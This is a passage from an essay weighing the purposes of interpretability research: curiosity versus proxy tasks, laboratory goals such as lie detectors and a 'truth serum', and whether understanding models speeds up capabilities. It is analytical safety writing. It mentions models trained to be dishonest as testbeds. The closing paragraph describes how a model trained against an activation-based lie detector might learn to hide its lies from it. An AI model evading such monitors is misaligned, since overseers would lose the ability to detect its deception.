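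It also brings Bau closer to Nanda, whose essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* does not reject curiosity. The essay treats exploration as one of two good ways to do research, but warns that researchers can spend too long on unproductive questions. It advises them to set a time limit and then check their findings on a proxy task. The result depends on the task chosen, so Galileo's observations would have failed if the task had been to spot ships, but passed if it had been to determine whether everything in the heavens circles the Earth.

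The story has other weaknesses as an argument. It is one famous success, so we can't tell from it how many curious people with good lenses found nothing important. Practical work also deserves a good deal of the credit, since Galileo's telescope depended on the spectacle trade and the senators rewarded him for its military use.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a critic of Nanda, argues that when researchers judge every method against simple baselines, the work that survives is whatever beat the baseline, which may not be the work that produced understanding. In the contest Aletheia's Quest, for example, a researcher who cared only about the score would have put most of the effort into the judge and learned little about how models represent a lie. But proxy tasks also protect researchers from fooling themselves. The contest exposed probes that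 looked excellent on familiar lies but reversed on new ones, which studying a single dataset would not have revealed.

The disagreement is partly about time. If dangerous systems are a few years away, work that may become useful in twenty is a low priority. Bau gives no forecast, and his case for the scientific purpose doesn't depend on one, because he thinks the questions are worth answering even if the answers have no practical use. Someone can accept this and still agree with Nanda about how to spend money meant for safety.

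### What other laboratories want

Outside Bau's group, most stated aims serve the adversarial purpose. Anthropic's alignment researchers want a "truth serum", a technique that would reliably make a model truthful to the best of its knowledge. They compared methods on a range of dishonest models in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), and the best ones involved fine-tuning on general examples of honesty and prompts that encouraged it. The UK AI Security Institute, where Cooney and colleagues work, wants lie detectors for auditing models, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents.

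Two newer organisations concentrate on tools. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds open software for examining AI systems and presents this as a public service. Goodfire, a company, develops and sells ways to inspect and adjust the features inside models. Their work is close to the debugging that Bau has advocated since his thesis, though a company has more reason to work on faults that customers will pay to fix.

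These aims can also serve Bau's second purpose. For example, what Amodei hopes to learn from models of DNA and proteins would add to human knowledge, as the chess study did. But no large laboratory studies internals mainly to teach people, which fits Bau's complaint.

### Whether understanding speeds up AI

Knowing how a model works may also help engineers build a more powerful one. Someone who worries about the pace of AI development could therefore object to all three purposes, since engineers can exploit a discovery made out of curiosity as easily as one made for safety.

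There is some evidence for this. Researchers at Stanford designed the language model H3 in 2022 using test tasks based on induction heads, a copying mechanism that interpretability researchers had described. Bau and his colleagues improved a model's performance on entity tracking by copying in activations from its fine-tuned version. Schut and colleagues chose the concepts they taught to grandmasters partly by whether those concepts could improve a weaker chess program.

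One reply is that such cases are rare and that models have improved mainly through more computing power, more data, and trial and error. This is plausible for the past, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that understanding internals will transform engineering. If researchers learn to debug networks as programmers debug code, their knowledge should help with performance as well as safety. Defenders can answer that finding a single fault takes much less knowledge than designing a better model, as the repair of Bau's image generator suggests.

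A better reply is that companies will go on building more capable models whether or not anyone understands them, so research that speeds them up a little may be worth doing if it makes faults much easier to find. Whether it is worth doing depends on the finding. A method for detecting lies adds little to a model's abilities, but researchers who discovered how a network learns efficiently would have more reason to think before publishing, because their work could make models much more capable.

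Publishing even pure safety work carries another risk. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train models specifically to defeat a published auditing method. They published theirs anyway, because prefilling was already well known and they thought the benefit of public awareness outweighed the risk. The risk would be more serious for a lie detector that reads activations. If developers trained a model until the detector stopped raising alarms, the model might become honest, or it might only learn to represent its lies in a form the detector misses.
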